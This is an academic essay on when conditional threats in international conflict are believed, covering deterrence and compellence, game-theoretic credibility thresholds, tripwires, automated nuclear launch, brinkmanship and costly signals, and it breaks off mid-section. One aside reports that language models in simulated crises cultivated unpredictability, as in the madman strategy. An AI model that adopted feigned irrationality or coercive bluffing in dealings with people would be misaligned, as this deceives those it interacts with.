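# The credibility of conditional threats: when a threat to escalate is believed, and when actions undercut it

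## What makes a conditional threat believable

A conditional threat is a statement that the speaker will impose a stated harm if and only if the other side takes, or fails to take, a stated action. Governments issue such threats in disputes over territory, alliances and weapons, and much of the theory about them grew out of the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener as well as the target, sometimes catastrophically, so the target has reason to doubt it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) wrote that threats in general have a "built-in implausibility" for this reason. Credibility is the probability the opponent assigns to the threatener carrying out the threat if its condition is met.

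Every conditional threat includes an assurance, which is a promise not to carry out the threat if the target complies. The assurance matters as much as the threat of harm, because someone who expects to be hurt whatever he does has no reason to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour, so the victim must know which conduct will bring violence and which will prevent it.

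### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to stop an opponent from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence uses a threat or limited force to make an opponent change what it is already doing or give something up. Schelling explained the difference with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat, and whoever comes along must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder job, because he has to drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop in time and only the other driver can prevent the crash.

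Deterrent and compellent threats also differ in timing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, since the opponent decides when, if ever, to cross the line. A compellent threat needs a deadline that leaves the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. A compellent demand is also vaguer than a deterrent one, because "go back" does not specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear.

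Theorists have disagreed about why deterrent threats should be easier to believe than compellent ones. Schelling argued on tactical grounds that a state can bind itself irrevocably to defend a position more easily than to attack one. Critics such as Alexander George replied that an attacker can get around such a defence with controlled pressure or "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to trigger the response. Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, a profile of the political scientist, credits Jervis with a better explanation. Psychologists had found that most people take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a state defending what it already holds should be more willing to run a shared risk of disaster, and its opponent should expect this. The argument is plausible, but it is weaker when each side sees itself as the defender.

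### Capability, resolve and credibility

Capability is the means to inflict the threatened harm. Resolve is the willingness to accept losses and risks for the issue at stake. Both are facts about the threatener, whereas credibility is the opponent's estimate of whether a particular threat will be carried out, so an opponent may believe one of a country's threats and doubt another.

In the standard illustration, Schelling observed that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, yet he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. The army was the same in both cases, but observers found it harder to imagine Washington choosing to fight for France. Schelling took the national boundary as a first, very tentative approximation of where threats stop being credible without any effort. A government hardly needs to announce that it will resist an attack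 on its own territory, but to protect anywhere else it has to persuade others that it would accept a war it could have stayed out of. Schelling argued that deterrence is about intentions, which military planners traditionally leave aside when they study an enemy's capabilities, and that the hardest part is communicating one's own.

He borrowed a second illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps a hand on the detonator. The London police leave him alone because they believe he would set it off and kill everyone nearby. As the chemist explains, having the explosive would not protect him by itself. He is safe as long as the police believe he would use it, whether or not he actually would.

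So an actor's credibility can differ from its resolve. A bluff, which is a threat that the threatener does not intend to carry out, succeeds when the opponent believes it anyway. A resolute actor may be disbelieved and have to fight a war that its opponent would have avoided had it known the actor was resolute. Schelling noted that nations have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the moment came, so even an opponent who knew the threatener's present intentions perfectly could not be sure what it would do.

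### The two-step game

The smallest useful model of deterrence has two players and two moves. The defender has threatened to punish the challenger for acting against the defender's interest. The challenger either acts or refrains. If it acts, the defender either carries out the threat or holds back. The payoffs below are invented and measure each side's gain or loss relative to the status quo.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
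|---|---|---|
| Challenger refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Challenger acts, defender holds back | +40 | −30 |
| Challenger acts, defender punishes | −60 | −50 |

Before the game, the defender announces, "If you act, I will punish you." If the challenger believes this, it compares −60 for acting with 0 for refraining, and refrains. Game theorists test such announcements by backward induction, solving the last move first and working back to the beginning.

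Suppose the threat has failed and the challenger has acted. The defender now loses 30 if it holds back and 50 if it punishes, so it holds back. A challenger that knows the payoffs in the table can predict this. It expects to gain 40 by acting and nothing by not acting, so it acts. Announcing the threat did not change the payoffs, so it gave the defender no new reason to punish, and the challenger ignores the threat.

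The result reverses if the defender loses 90 when a challenge goes unanswered and 80 when it fights. It will now punish, because 80 is the smaller loss. The challenger foresees this and refrains, so the defender never has to punish. The threat is credible even though carrying it out would leave the defender 80 worse off and the challenger only 60. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a lecture on credible commitments, specifically refutes the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than its maker. Credibility depends on how the defender's own two options compare once a challenge has occurred. Schelling's everyday example is a pedestrian who stops a truck by walking out against the lights.

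The problem is acute for nuclear threats. Many classical models of deterrence treat conflict as the worst outcome for both players, so a rational player would never retaliate, and by backward induction every threat to do so is empty. One response is to relax the assumption of rationality. Schelling called it a paradox of deterrence that being, or seeming, fully rational and in control does not always help a government. In *Double Deterrence*, Zagare (2023) objects that a theory whose players are rational at one point and irrational at another is logically inconsistent, and that writers can draw almost any conclusion from it. Theorists who share the classical assumptions reach opposite views on whether it would be good for more states, including Iran, to acquire nuclear weapons. Zagare and Marc Kilgour built an alternative, Perfect Deterrence Theory, in which the players are always rational,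 or at least purposeful.

Zagare's complaint about consistency seems right, but it does not rule out every threat that would hurt the defender to carry out. The bleak result above holds only if the defender prefers holding back and the challenger knows it. In an actual crisis, the challenger rarely knows the defender's preference. It has to estimate how the defender ranks its options, and it will usually be unsure whether punishment will follow.

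### How much belief a threat needs

Call the challenger's gain from an unopposed action g, its loss if the defender punishes c, and the probability it assigns to punishment p. This p is the threat's credibility. If the challenger acts, it gains g with probability 1 − p and loses c with probability p, so that on average it can expect

(1 − p)g − pc.

Refraining brings 0. The challenger therefore refrains when (1 − p)g is smaller than pc, which rearranges to

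p > g / (g + c).

With the figures in the table, g = 40 and c = 60, so the threshold is 40/100, or 0.4. A challenger that puts the chance of punishment at exactly 0.4 expects to break even by acting, since 0.6 × 40 and 0.4 × 60 both equal 24. If it puts the chance at 0.3, it expects to gain 10 by acting. At 0.5, it expects to lose 10, so it does not act. Later sections use 0.4 as the level this belief must exceed for a threat to deter.

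In this example, a threat still deters when the challenger puts the probability of punishment, p, at 0.45 and so expects the defender to back down more often than not. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is one half when the two are equal and one tenth when the loss from punishment is nine times the gain from the action. The same formula covers compellence if g stands for what the target keeps by refusing a demand without being punished. It assumes that a target that complies is left alone, and it leaves out attitudes toward risk.

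A larger threat can deter less than a moderate one because the challenger is less likely to believe it. If the defender raises the punishment from 60 to 360, the p needed for deterrence falls from 0.4 to 0.1. But a larger punishment generally does more harm to the defender too, through retaliation, casualties or damage to its standing with allies, and the challenger takes this into account when it estimates p. Suppose it estimates p at 0.5 for the moderate threat and 0.05 for the larger one. The moderate threat deters it because 0.5 is above the required 0.4. The larger threat fails because 0.05 is below 0.1, and the challenger expects to gain 20 by acting (0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 360 = 38 − 18 = 20).

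Schelling argued that tanks sent to control a riot may lack credibility "because they threaten too much", since the crowd doubts that the crews will run people over or open fire to protect the vehicles. A bumper that gives a mild electric shock would deter the crowd better. He also imagined the United States publishing rules for the Soviet bloc and threatening general war over every minor infraction. Such a threat could enforce anything if the Soviets believed it, but they would more likely expect Washington to reconsider and find a way to give them one more chance.

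How far credibility falls as the punishment grows has to be determined from evidence, because it can't be derived from the formula. A defender gains from threatening a larger punishment as long as belief in the threat falls more slowly than the threshold.

### Why plain statements are suspect

If the danger lies in the challenger's ignorance, the defender could simply tell it the truth. Fearon (1995) considered this possibility in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which set the terms for much of the later work. Because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and both should want to share any information that would help them find it. Fearon asked why, then, German leaders in 1914 did not just ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

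His answer has two parts. Leaders have private information, meaning that they know things about their own forces and their own willingness to fight that others cannot observe. They also have an incentive to misrepresent it. A state wants to avoid war, but it wants a good deal as well, and a state that others think ready to fight gets better deals. (The incentive sometimes runs the other way. A government may hide its strength to protect a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight so as not to look like the aggressor.)

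The two-step game shows why a plain statement can fail to deter. Suppose that defenders are either resolute and would punish, or irresolute and would not, and that the challenger sees a 0.3 chance of facing a resolute one. That is below the 0.4 needed to deter it, so it will act unless it learns something new. If the words "We will fight" could lift its belief above 0.4, an irresolute defender would say them too, because it also wants to be left alone and loses nothing by saying them. The challenger hears the same words from both types, so its belief stays at 0.3 and it acts.

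Fearon proved a more general version. In his model, the challenger chooses how much to take, and the other side then acquiesces or goes to war. Taking more increases both the risk of war and the challenger's gain if the other side acquiesces. Unless war would be too damaging to the challenger, its best choice normally carries some risk of war. Fearon then lets the other side announce beforehand which interests it would fight for. If the announcement doesn't change either side's payoffs, the challenger takes the same amount whatever the announcement is (leaving aside cases in which it chooses the amount at random), and war is just as likely as it would be without the announcement.

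Fearon's main illustration is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threatening language or military measures by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The warning was sincere but made little impression. German leaders had already discounted it, because an irresolute Russia would have sent the same message. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had written to his ambassador in London that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The episode is suggestive but contested evidence for the theory. Fearon notes that an important school of historians, associated with Fritz Fischer, thinks that Germany wanted the war. If that is right, disbelief explains less of what happened.

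The theory treats talk as worthless only when speaking leaves the payoffs unchanged. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes a common situation in which speaking changes them. A threat over one issue may cause a breach in relations that harms the two countries' dealings on others. A government that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk by not bluffing, so a diplomatic threat can carry information even if making it requires no immediate sacrifice. This narrows Fearon's result without refuting it. Fearon also allows an exception for states that expect to meet often enough in similar disputes that a reputation is worth protecting.

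### Signals and indices

An opponent needs evidence that one of the two types of defender is more likely to produce than the other. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Jervis, 1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture by which an actor conveys its intentions "on the cheap", and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest actor. An index, in Snyder's summary, is too costly to fake or too integral to the actor's basic make-up. Snyder equates signals with what later scholars call "cheap talk", and indices with "costly signals". The match is close but not exact, because an index may cost nothing extra to display if it is a feature the actor could not easily change. Today's "costly signal" is therefore a kind of index in Jervis's terms, not a signal.

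Suppose the challenger who starts with a 0.3 probability that the defender is resolute observes conduct that nine in ten resolute governments would show, but only three in ten irresolute ones. Out of a hundred defenders, 30 are resolute and 27 of those behave this way; 70 are irresolute and 21 of those do. So 27 of the 48 governments that behave this way would fight, and the challenger's belief rises to about 0.56, well past the threshold of 0.4. The conduct is far from proof of resolve, since many irresolute governments show it too, but it raises the challenger's belief because they show it less often than resolute ones.

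Jervis also examined how actors manipulate indices. Once observers treat something as a reliable sign of resolve, irresolute actors have a motive to fake it. Leaders may fake even a show of temper, which looks like an index because few people can change their own character. Schelling took Nikita Khrushchev's shoe-thumping at the United Nations as evidence that senior Soviet officials knew how to put on a performance. Whether something counts as an index depends on how hard it is to fake at the time, so opponents have to keep reassessing it.

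An opponent who distrusts a threatener's words can still check whether the threatener has left itself a way out or has moved, as Schelling put it, into a position where it cannot fail to react as it said it would. It can also consider how burdensome the threatener's signals were, and whether a government unwilling to fight would have accepted that burden. Fearon's examples of such signals include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and stationing forces abroad. Finally, the opponent can look at what the threatener did when someone tested its earlier threats.

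## Commitment, automatic response and shared risk

In the two-step game, a challenged defender held back because it would lose 50 by punishing and only 30 by holding back. The defender could change that comparison beforehand by making a commitment, a step that changes its later options or payoffs so that carrying out the threat becomes its best or only choice. Schelling described several such steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and returned to them in *Arms and Influence*. For threats so destructive that nobody would choose to carry them out, he proposed threatening a risk of the disaster instead of the disaster itself.

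### Giving up the option to retreat

An army that burns the bridges behind it has to fight if the enemy advances. In the game, this deletes the row in which the defender holds back. The challenger now gets 0 if it refrains and loses 60 if it acts, so it refrains. The defender gains by having fewer choices, because it keeps the 30 it would have lost to an unanswered challenge.

A defender that can't remove its option to back down can sometimes make backing down worse for itself. If backing down brings an extra penalty of more than 20, the total loss from holding back exceeds 50, and punishing becomes the smaller loss. Leaders can create such a penalty by making the threat in public, where voters may punish them for breaking their word (an audience cost, which the next section covers), or by staking their country's standing with its other allies.

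The opponent has to see the commitment in time to respond. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver notices and can still steer. If the other driver is looking elsewhere, or has just thrown out his own wheel, they crash. Schelling noted that burning bridges is not enough to make an enemy retreat. An army would have to set fire to the grass behind it with the wind blowing toward the enemy.

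In the introduction to *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states rarely tie their hands in this way, because a binding commitment could drag them into a war they would rather avoid. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough for a member to stay out of an ally's war without violating it. He also finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty in that period, although terms this loose are hard to violate. One exception is Lyndon Johnson, who believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. Reiter thinks leaders avoid some methods of tying their hands precisely because those methods would work.

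### Tripwire forces

Because a country can find a way out of a treaty, the United States has also stationed soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them. Such a tripwire force is too small to stop or noticeably slow an attack, but it is meant to bring the defender into the war. The standard example is West Berlin, a Western enclave inside East Germany. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops could do there and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would put American honour and reputation at stake and might lead the public to demand revenge. Moscow would foresee this and leave the city alone. In the two-step game, the deaths add to the defender's loss from holding back. If that loss rises from 30 to 60, it exceeds the loss of 50 from punishing the attacker, so punishing becomes the better option.

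Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that soldiers' deaths would have so large an effect. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, yet Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. American peacekeepers suffered casualties in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, and both times Washington eventually withdrew its forces without a public backlash. Peacekeepers are only loosely comparable to a garrison guarding a formal ally, but these two cases show that a government can withdraw after losing soldiers.

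The survey evidence is mixed. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to expel an invader from a neighbouring country and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly when they read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain. But both studies concerned leaders who had broken their word, so it is hard to tell how much the deaths would matter without a prior threat. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire argument more directly, in experiments published in 2023 about forces already stationed abroad. Reiter and Poast report that the effects across a range of conflicts were "contextually restricted, substantively limited, or non-existent".

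A survey can't reproduce the news coverage and speeches that would follow real deaths. Rachel Stein's work on revenge, which Reiter and Poast also cite, suggests that those speeches matter a good deal. She argues that a leader can use the public's desire for revenge to build support for war, but that this desire doesn't force a reluctant leader to fight. If she is right, the president would still have the choice that the tripwire was supposed to remove, and could use the deaths to win support for war or play them down to avoid it.

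A defender that wants revenge may still hold back if a counter-attack would be too damaging. In a fait accompli, the attacker conquers territory before reinforcements arrive. It may then fortify an island or a mountain range, so that a counter-attack would bring heavier losses. Suppose the garrison's deaths have raised the defender's loss from holding back to 60, but its loss from punishing the attacker has risen from 50 to 80 because of the conquest. The defender then holds back. Reiter and Poast raised this concern about the Baltic states, where NATO had one battalion in each country when they wrote. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

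West Berlin is weaker evidence for tripwires than it seemed in 1966. According to Reiter and Poast, archives opened since then indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s intended to invade the city. Soviet and East German officials discussed refugees, the East German economy and Western recognition, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison deterred nothing because nobody planned an attack. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since officials may also fail to discuss an option because everyone knows it would mean war.

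Reiter and Poast recommend forces large enough to shift the local balance of power. North Korea did not attack in 1949, when the United States had a substantial force in the South, but did attack in 1950, when only a small one remained. This suggests that the size of the force mattered, though the first Soviet nuclear test and the Communist victory in China, both in 1949, also changed the North's position. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence held better for allies with a larger share of American capabilities on their own soil. It failed more often where American forces were nearby but not on the ally's territory. Their measure can't show whether troops deter an attack because it would kill them or because they might defeat it.

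*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends the small force, arguing that nationalism, which operates in every country, ties the defender's hands once it has deployed even a few soldiers. Musgrave and Ward's results count against this, at least for the American public. Reiter's book adds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send troops to Europe in order to tie their own hands. An opponent might still have treated the troops as a tripwire.

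### Delegating and automating the response

A leader who might back down from carrying out a threat can give the decision to someone less likely to back down. Schelling mentioned proposals for "nuclear sharing", which would have given the means of retaliation to those most determined to use it. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. In the extreme version, the decision is left to a machine, which would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless it was programmed to take them into account.

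The closest real system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once active, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, launch authority passed to a protected bunker. Three officers there were to launch small command rockets that would fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). The final step therefore still depended on people, and Reiter denies that Perimeter gave computers the ability to start a nuclear war. Perimeter also addressed a narrower problem than the one Schelling had in mind, because it provided for retaliation after a nuclear attack had killed the leadership but did nothing to make a threat over a lesser issue believable.

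There is no historical case of a state using automated launch to coerce another, so the evidence comes from experiments. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran three in Britain for *Delegating Destruction*. In the scenario used in all three, it is 2030 and Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other he announces that an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

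To measure credibility, the studies asked respondents to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line. Respondents also said how much they would support Britain in crossing it. In the first two studies, each person answered questions about only one of the two explicit threats, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) in the third saw both, in random order. The second and third studies dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

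| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Opposition to crossing the line | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
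| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher by 0.18 on a seven-point scale | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs are closest to the people who would make the decision, and their answers fit the theory least well. Automation hardly changed their estimate of the danger. But *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when the threat came from an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive backing down from a machine. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

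All respondents in that earlier version had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Among the MPs, the perceived chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3 per cent after the vague warning to 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat that left Putin in control. Making the threat explicit raised the MPs' estimate more than automating it did. The scenario also included intelligence confirming that Putin had given the order, so this result does not contradict Fearon's argument about costless talk.

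Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents under automation could help the coercer, since a frightened target may back down, but this fear also weakens the assurance that complying will prevent nuclear use. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. On these averages, respondents had no more reason to comply than before, because automation weakened the assurance about as much as it strengthened the threat. Many of them still became more opposed to crossing the line, which suggests that they were reacting to the overall level of danger.

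A real government would also have to convince its opponent that the system existed and was switched on, whereas the experiments stipulated both. China, France, Britain and the United States have made some public commitment to keep human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that there are still no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to the principle.

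### The threat that leaves something to chance

Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a general war. A defender with 70 at stake would not choose such a war, and its opponent knows this. But the defender may be able to take a step that carries a 5 per cent risk of general war even though neither side wants one, such as sending an armoured column to Berlin after the Soviets have closed the roads. The expected loss from that risk is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which a side with 70 at stake can accept but a side with 40 at stake cannot.

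The threshold from the previous section, g / (g + c), gives exact limits of 70/1,070 (about 6.5 per cent) for the first side and 40/1,040 (about 3.8 per cent) for the second. A 5 per cent risk lies between them, so the defender can deter with the threat of a war that will probably not happen, provided the risk is real.

Schelling distinguished a threat that leaves something to chance from the vaguer policy of keeping the enemy guessing. A government that says it may or may not retaliate has admitted that it still has a choice, and the opponent can guess that it will choose not to. In a threat that leaves something to chance, the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. War might come through a false alarm, a misread troop movement or a commander exceeding his orders. Schelling thought this danger was real because even orderly governments make decisions imperfectly in a crisis.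 The outcome can depend on who is present and which studies are finished.

He called the deliberate creation of such a risk brinkmanship. In his account, the brink is a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery toward the chasm, so nobody on it knows exactly how dangerous the next step is. A person in a rowing boat who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" becomes believable only when he starts rocking it. A government also has to act to create the risk, because it can't raise the chance of war from 2 to 7 per cent merely by announcing the new figure.

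Fighting a limited war is one way to raise the risk of general war, and Schelling used this idea to revise his account of the tripwire. He compared the Western forces in Europe to a series of wires, each with some chance of setting off general war, so that the risk rises as an attacker crosses more of them. On this view, a small force may deter an attack even if Washington is not certain to avenge it. Limited war could also deter an attacker who expected to win it, since winning would not remove the danger of a larger war.

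The method also suits compellence. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a general war if a certain number comes up. The threatener shows the opponent that only compliance will stop the box. If the risk is 1 per cent a week, it accumulates to about 3.9 per cent after four weeks. That is just over the limit for a side with 40 at stake, while a side with 70 at stake could plan to hold out for six weeks. The risk has to be small because it begins before the opponent has had time to comply.

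Surviving one such crisis does not prove that the next will be safe. Schelling compared these crises to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to think the game harmless. By contrast, a threat of certain retaliation loses its credibility as soon as the opponent defies it and nothing happens.

### Brinkmanship as a contest of resolve

The political scientist Robert Powell turned these ideas into formal models, many of them set out in his *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In a basic version, two states take turns choosing whether to give in or escalate, and escalating raises the probability that events will run out of control. A state's resolve is the greatest risk of disaster it would accept to prevail rather than give in. In one example, one state's resolve is 6.5 per cent and the other's is 3.8 per cent.

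If each side knew the other's resolve, the side with 40 at stake would see that its opponent could go further and would give way before a crisis began. In practice neither side knows the other's limit, so an irresolute state may escalate, hoping its opponent will quit first.

Suppose that the side with 40 at stake opens with a step carrying a 1 per cent risk of disaster, an expected loss of 10. The side with 70 at stake can give in or answer with the 5 per cent step, an expected loss of 50. If it answers and its opponent does not yield, it will give in, having run the risk for nothing. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if it thinks the opponent will yield at least three times in four, since 0.95 × 0.75 × 70 is about 50. If it is less confident than that, it gives in and the bluffer wins. Powell showed that, under such uncertainty, the more resolute state does not always prevail. In a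 2015 article he added military power to the model, so that a state using more force in a limited war improved its chances of winning but also raised the risk of nuclear escalation.

Scholars dispute whether governments behave like this. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* observes that brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility of a war that nobody intends. Reiter replies that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and that crises become wars when one side wants war. He considers the objection that such wars are rare because brinkmanship makes targets concede before anything goes wrong. But in two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states, he finds no example of successful brinkmanship, with the partial exception of the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Brinkmanship*, a lecture from the University of California, San Diego, presents the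 Six-Day War of 1967 as a case of brinkmanship that ended in war. But Israel began that war with a deliberate first strike, which fits Reiter's account at least as well.

The absence of accidental wars is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each of twenty crises had carried a 2 per cent risk of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would still have been about two in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Reiter's search for successful brinkmanship is stronger evidence, though it can't count challenges that fear of escalation deterred.

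Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, question how much is left to chance. Unless a doomsday machine exists, they write, "leaders still must make a conscious choice to use nuclear weapons". The false alarm of 26 September 1983 is evidence for both views. A Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error and did not report it to his superiors. The malfunction was outside anyone's control, but it could have led to war only through the decisions of Petrov and his superiors.

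### Seeming irrational

A leader can also leave his options as they are and try to persuade the opponent that he doesn't weigh costs as other people do. Ellsberg discussed this in 1959 in *The Political Uses of Madness*, and it later became known as the madman theory. If the opponent believes that a leader does not care about a war costing 1,000, it expects him to carry out a threat that no sensible person would. Richard Nixon tried to give this impression in negotiations with North Vietnam. (Some of the language models in the simulated crises discussed later also cultivated unpredictability.)

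Reiter concludes that attempts by Nixon, Mao and Khrushchev to feign madness all failed and that observers usually dismiss such displays as theatre. This fits Jervis's point that leaders can fake a show of temper. Reiter also finds no instance of a suicidally mad leader coming to power.

Roseanne McManus reached a more qualified view in a 2019 article on leaders with a reputation for madness. She distinguished leaders who seem to calculate rationally but have extreme preferences from those who seem not to calculate rationally at all, and asked whether the apparent madness was confined to particular situations or was part of the leader's character. Using the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argued that extreme preferences in a particular situation help most in bargaining. This may be because an opponent can hope to satisfy a leader who is fanatical about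 one issue, but has little reason to make concessions to one who might attack anyway.

In a 2021 statistical study, McManus found that being seen as mad harms a leader's general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges outside a crisis. It sometimes hurt leaders during crises too, though it could help under certain conditions. In survey experiments published in 2023, Joshua Schwartz found limited bargaining advantages abroad and significant political damage at home. The strategy of appearing mad therefore has some experimental support, but a leader who adopts it may lose more than he gains.

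### The price of giving up control

The steps that make these threats believable also take away some of the threatener's power to stop. That does not matter if the threat works, but threats fail for reasons the threatener can't foresee. Schelling mentioned opponents who are impetuous, who have gone too far to turn back, or who can't control their own allies and commanders.

Suppose an opponent will certainly take something worth 70 to the defender unless a threat deters it. If the defender makes war automatic, it loses 1,000 whenever the threat fails, so the threat is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 7 per cent. If the defender instead threatens a 5 per cent risk of war, its expected loss when the threat fails is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 70 = 116.5, and the threat is worth making if the chance of failure is below about 60 per cent. Schelling favoured moderate risks for this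 reason. With a one-in-twenty risk, he wrote, a government whose threat has failed still has nineteen-to-one odds of avoiding general war.

Those odds still leave a chance of a catastrophe that neither side would have chosen. *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, a commentary on the History News Network, objects that leaving the threat to chance also leaves the war to chance. According to Reiter, governments understand this and prefer to sink costs, which means taking expensive measures in advance that add to their credibility but leave them free to stay out of the war.

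## Costly signals and public threats

Words alone did not deter the challenger in the two-step game, so a resolved defender needs a signal that an unresolved one would lose too much by copying. Economists developed this idea of a costly signal before scholars of war adopted it. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, education adds nothing to productivity, but employers can still use it to judge workers' ability because less able workers find it harder to obtain.

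*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to send a costly signal. Sinking costs means accepting a loss immediately, whatever happens later. Tying hands means taking a step that brings a loss only if the leader later backs down. Most real signals combine the two, but they work so differently that it helps to consider them separately.

### How a sunk cost separates two types

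Suppose a defender holds territory that a challenger wants. A resolved defender values the territory at 80 and expects 20 from fighting for it, after accounting for the damage and the chance of losing. An unresolved defender values it at 30 and would give it up if challenged, leaving it with 0. (Keeping the territory counts as a gain here, whereas the earlier table set the status quo at zero.) The challenger can't tell which type it faces. It puts the chance that the defender is resolved at 0.3, below the 0.4 needed to deter it, so without a signal it challenges.

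The defender can now pay a cost publicly before the challenger decides. If paying deters the challenger, the resolved defender ends up with 80 minus the cost instead of 20, so it will pay up to 60. The unresolved defender ends up with 30 minus the cost instead of 0, so it will pay up to 30. Only the resolved defender will therefore pay a cost between 30 and 60. A challenger that sees a payment of 45 can infer that the defender is resolved, so it refrains, as assumed. If it sees no payment, it infers that the defender is unresolved and takes the territory.

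The resolved defender will spend the smallest amount that works, slightly more than 30, and finish with almost 50. If the challenger could see its resolve, the defender would not need to spend anything and would keep the full 80. A pure sunk cost gives the defender no reason to fight rather than give in if the challenger acts anyway, because the money is gone either way.

At a cost of 20, bluffing becomes attractive. If every unresolved defender paid, the challenger would learn nothing from the payment and would act, so bluffing would stop being worthwhile. In equilibrium, only some unresolved defenders pay. Out of a hundred defenders, the 30 resolved ones and 45 of the 70 unresolved ones pay, so the challenger believes that a defender who has paid is resolved with probability 30/75, or exactly 0.4. At that probability the challenger is indifferent between acting and refraining, and it refrains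 two times in three. A bluffer therefore gains 30 two times in three, an average of 20, which equals the cost of bluffing.

At a cost above 60, nobody pays. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, found the same pattern when she modelled states deciding whether to join a body such as the World Trade Organization. Only a cost in the middle range leads reliable states to join and unreliable ones to stay out. If joining costs more than that, even reliable states stay out, and if it costs less, unreliable states join and then break the rules.

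That middle range does not always exist. How much an actor will give up to send a signal depends on how much better off it would be if the challenger left it alone, and an unresolved actor can have more to gain. If the unresolved defender valued the territory at 70, it would give up as much as 70 to be left alone, while the resolved defender, which can fall back on fighting, would still give up only 60. No sunk cost could then show that a defender was resolved. A real challenger would also have to know roughly what each type stands to gain and how much the defender gave up to send the signal, and governments conceal both.

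### How tied hands work

Suppose the unresolved defender expects −20 from fighting, and its leader makes a public threat that would lose him 25 with voters if he backed down. He would now rather fight. A public threat can therefore make a defender fight when it would otherwise have given in, whereas a sunk cost can only reveal what a defender was already going to do.

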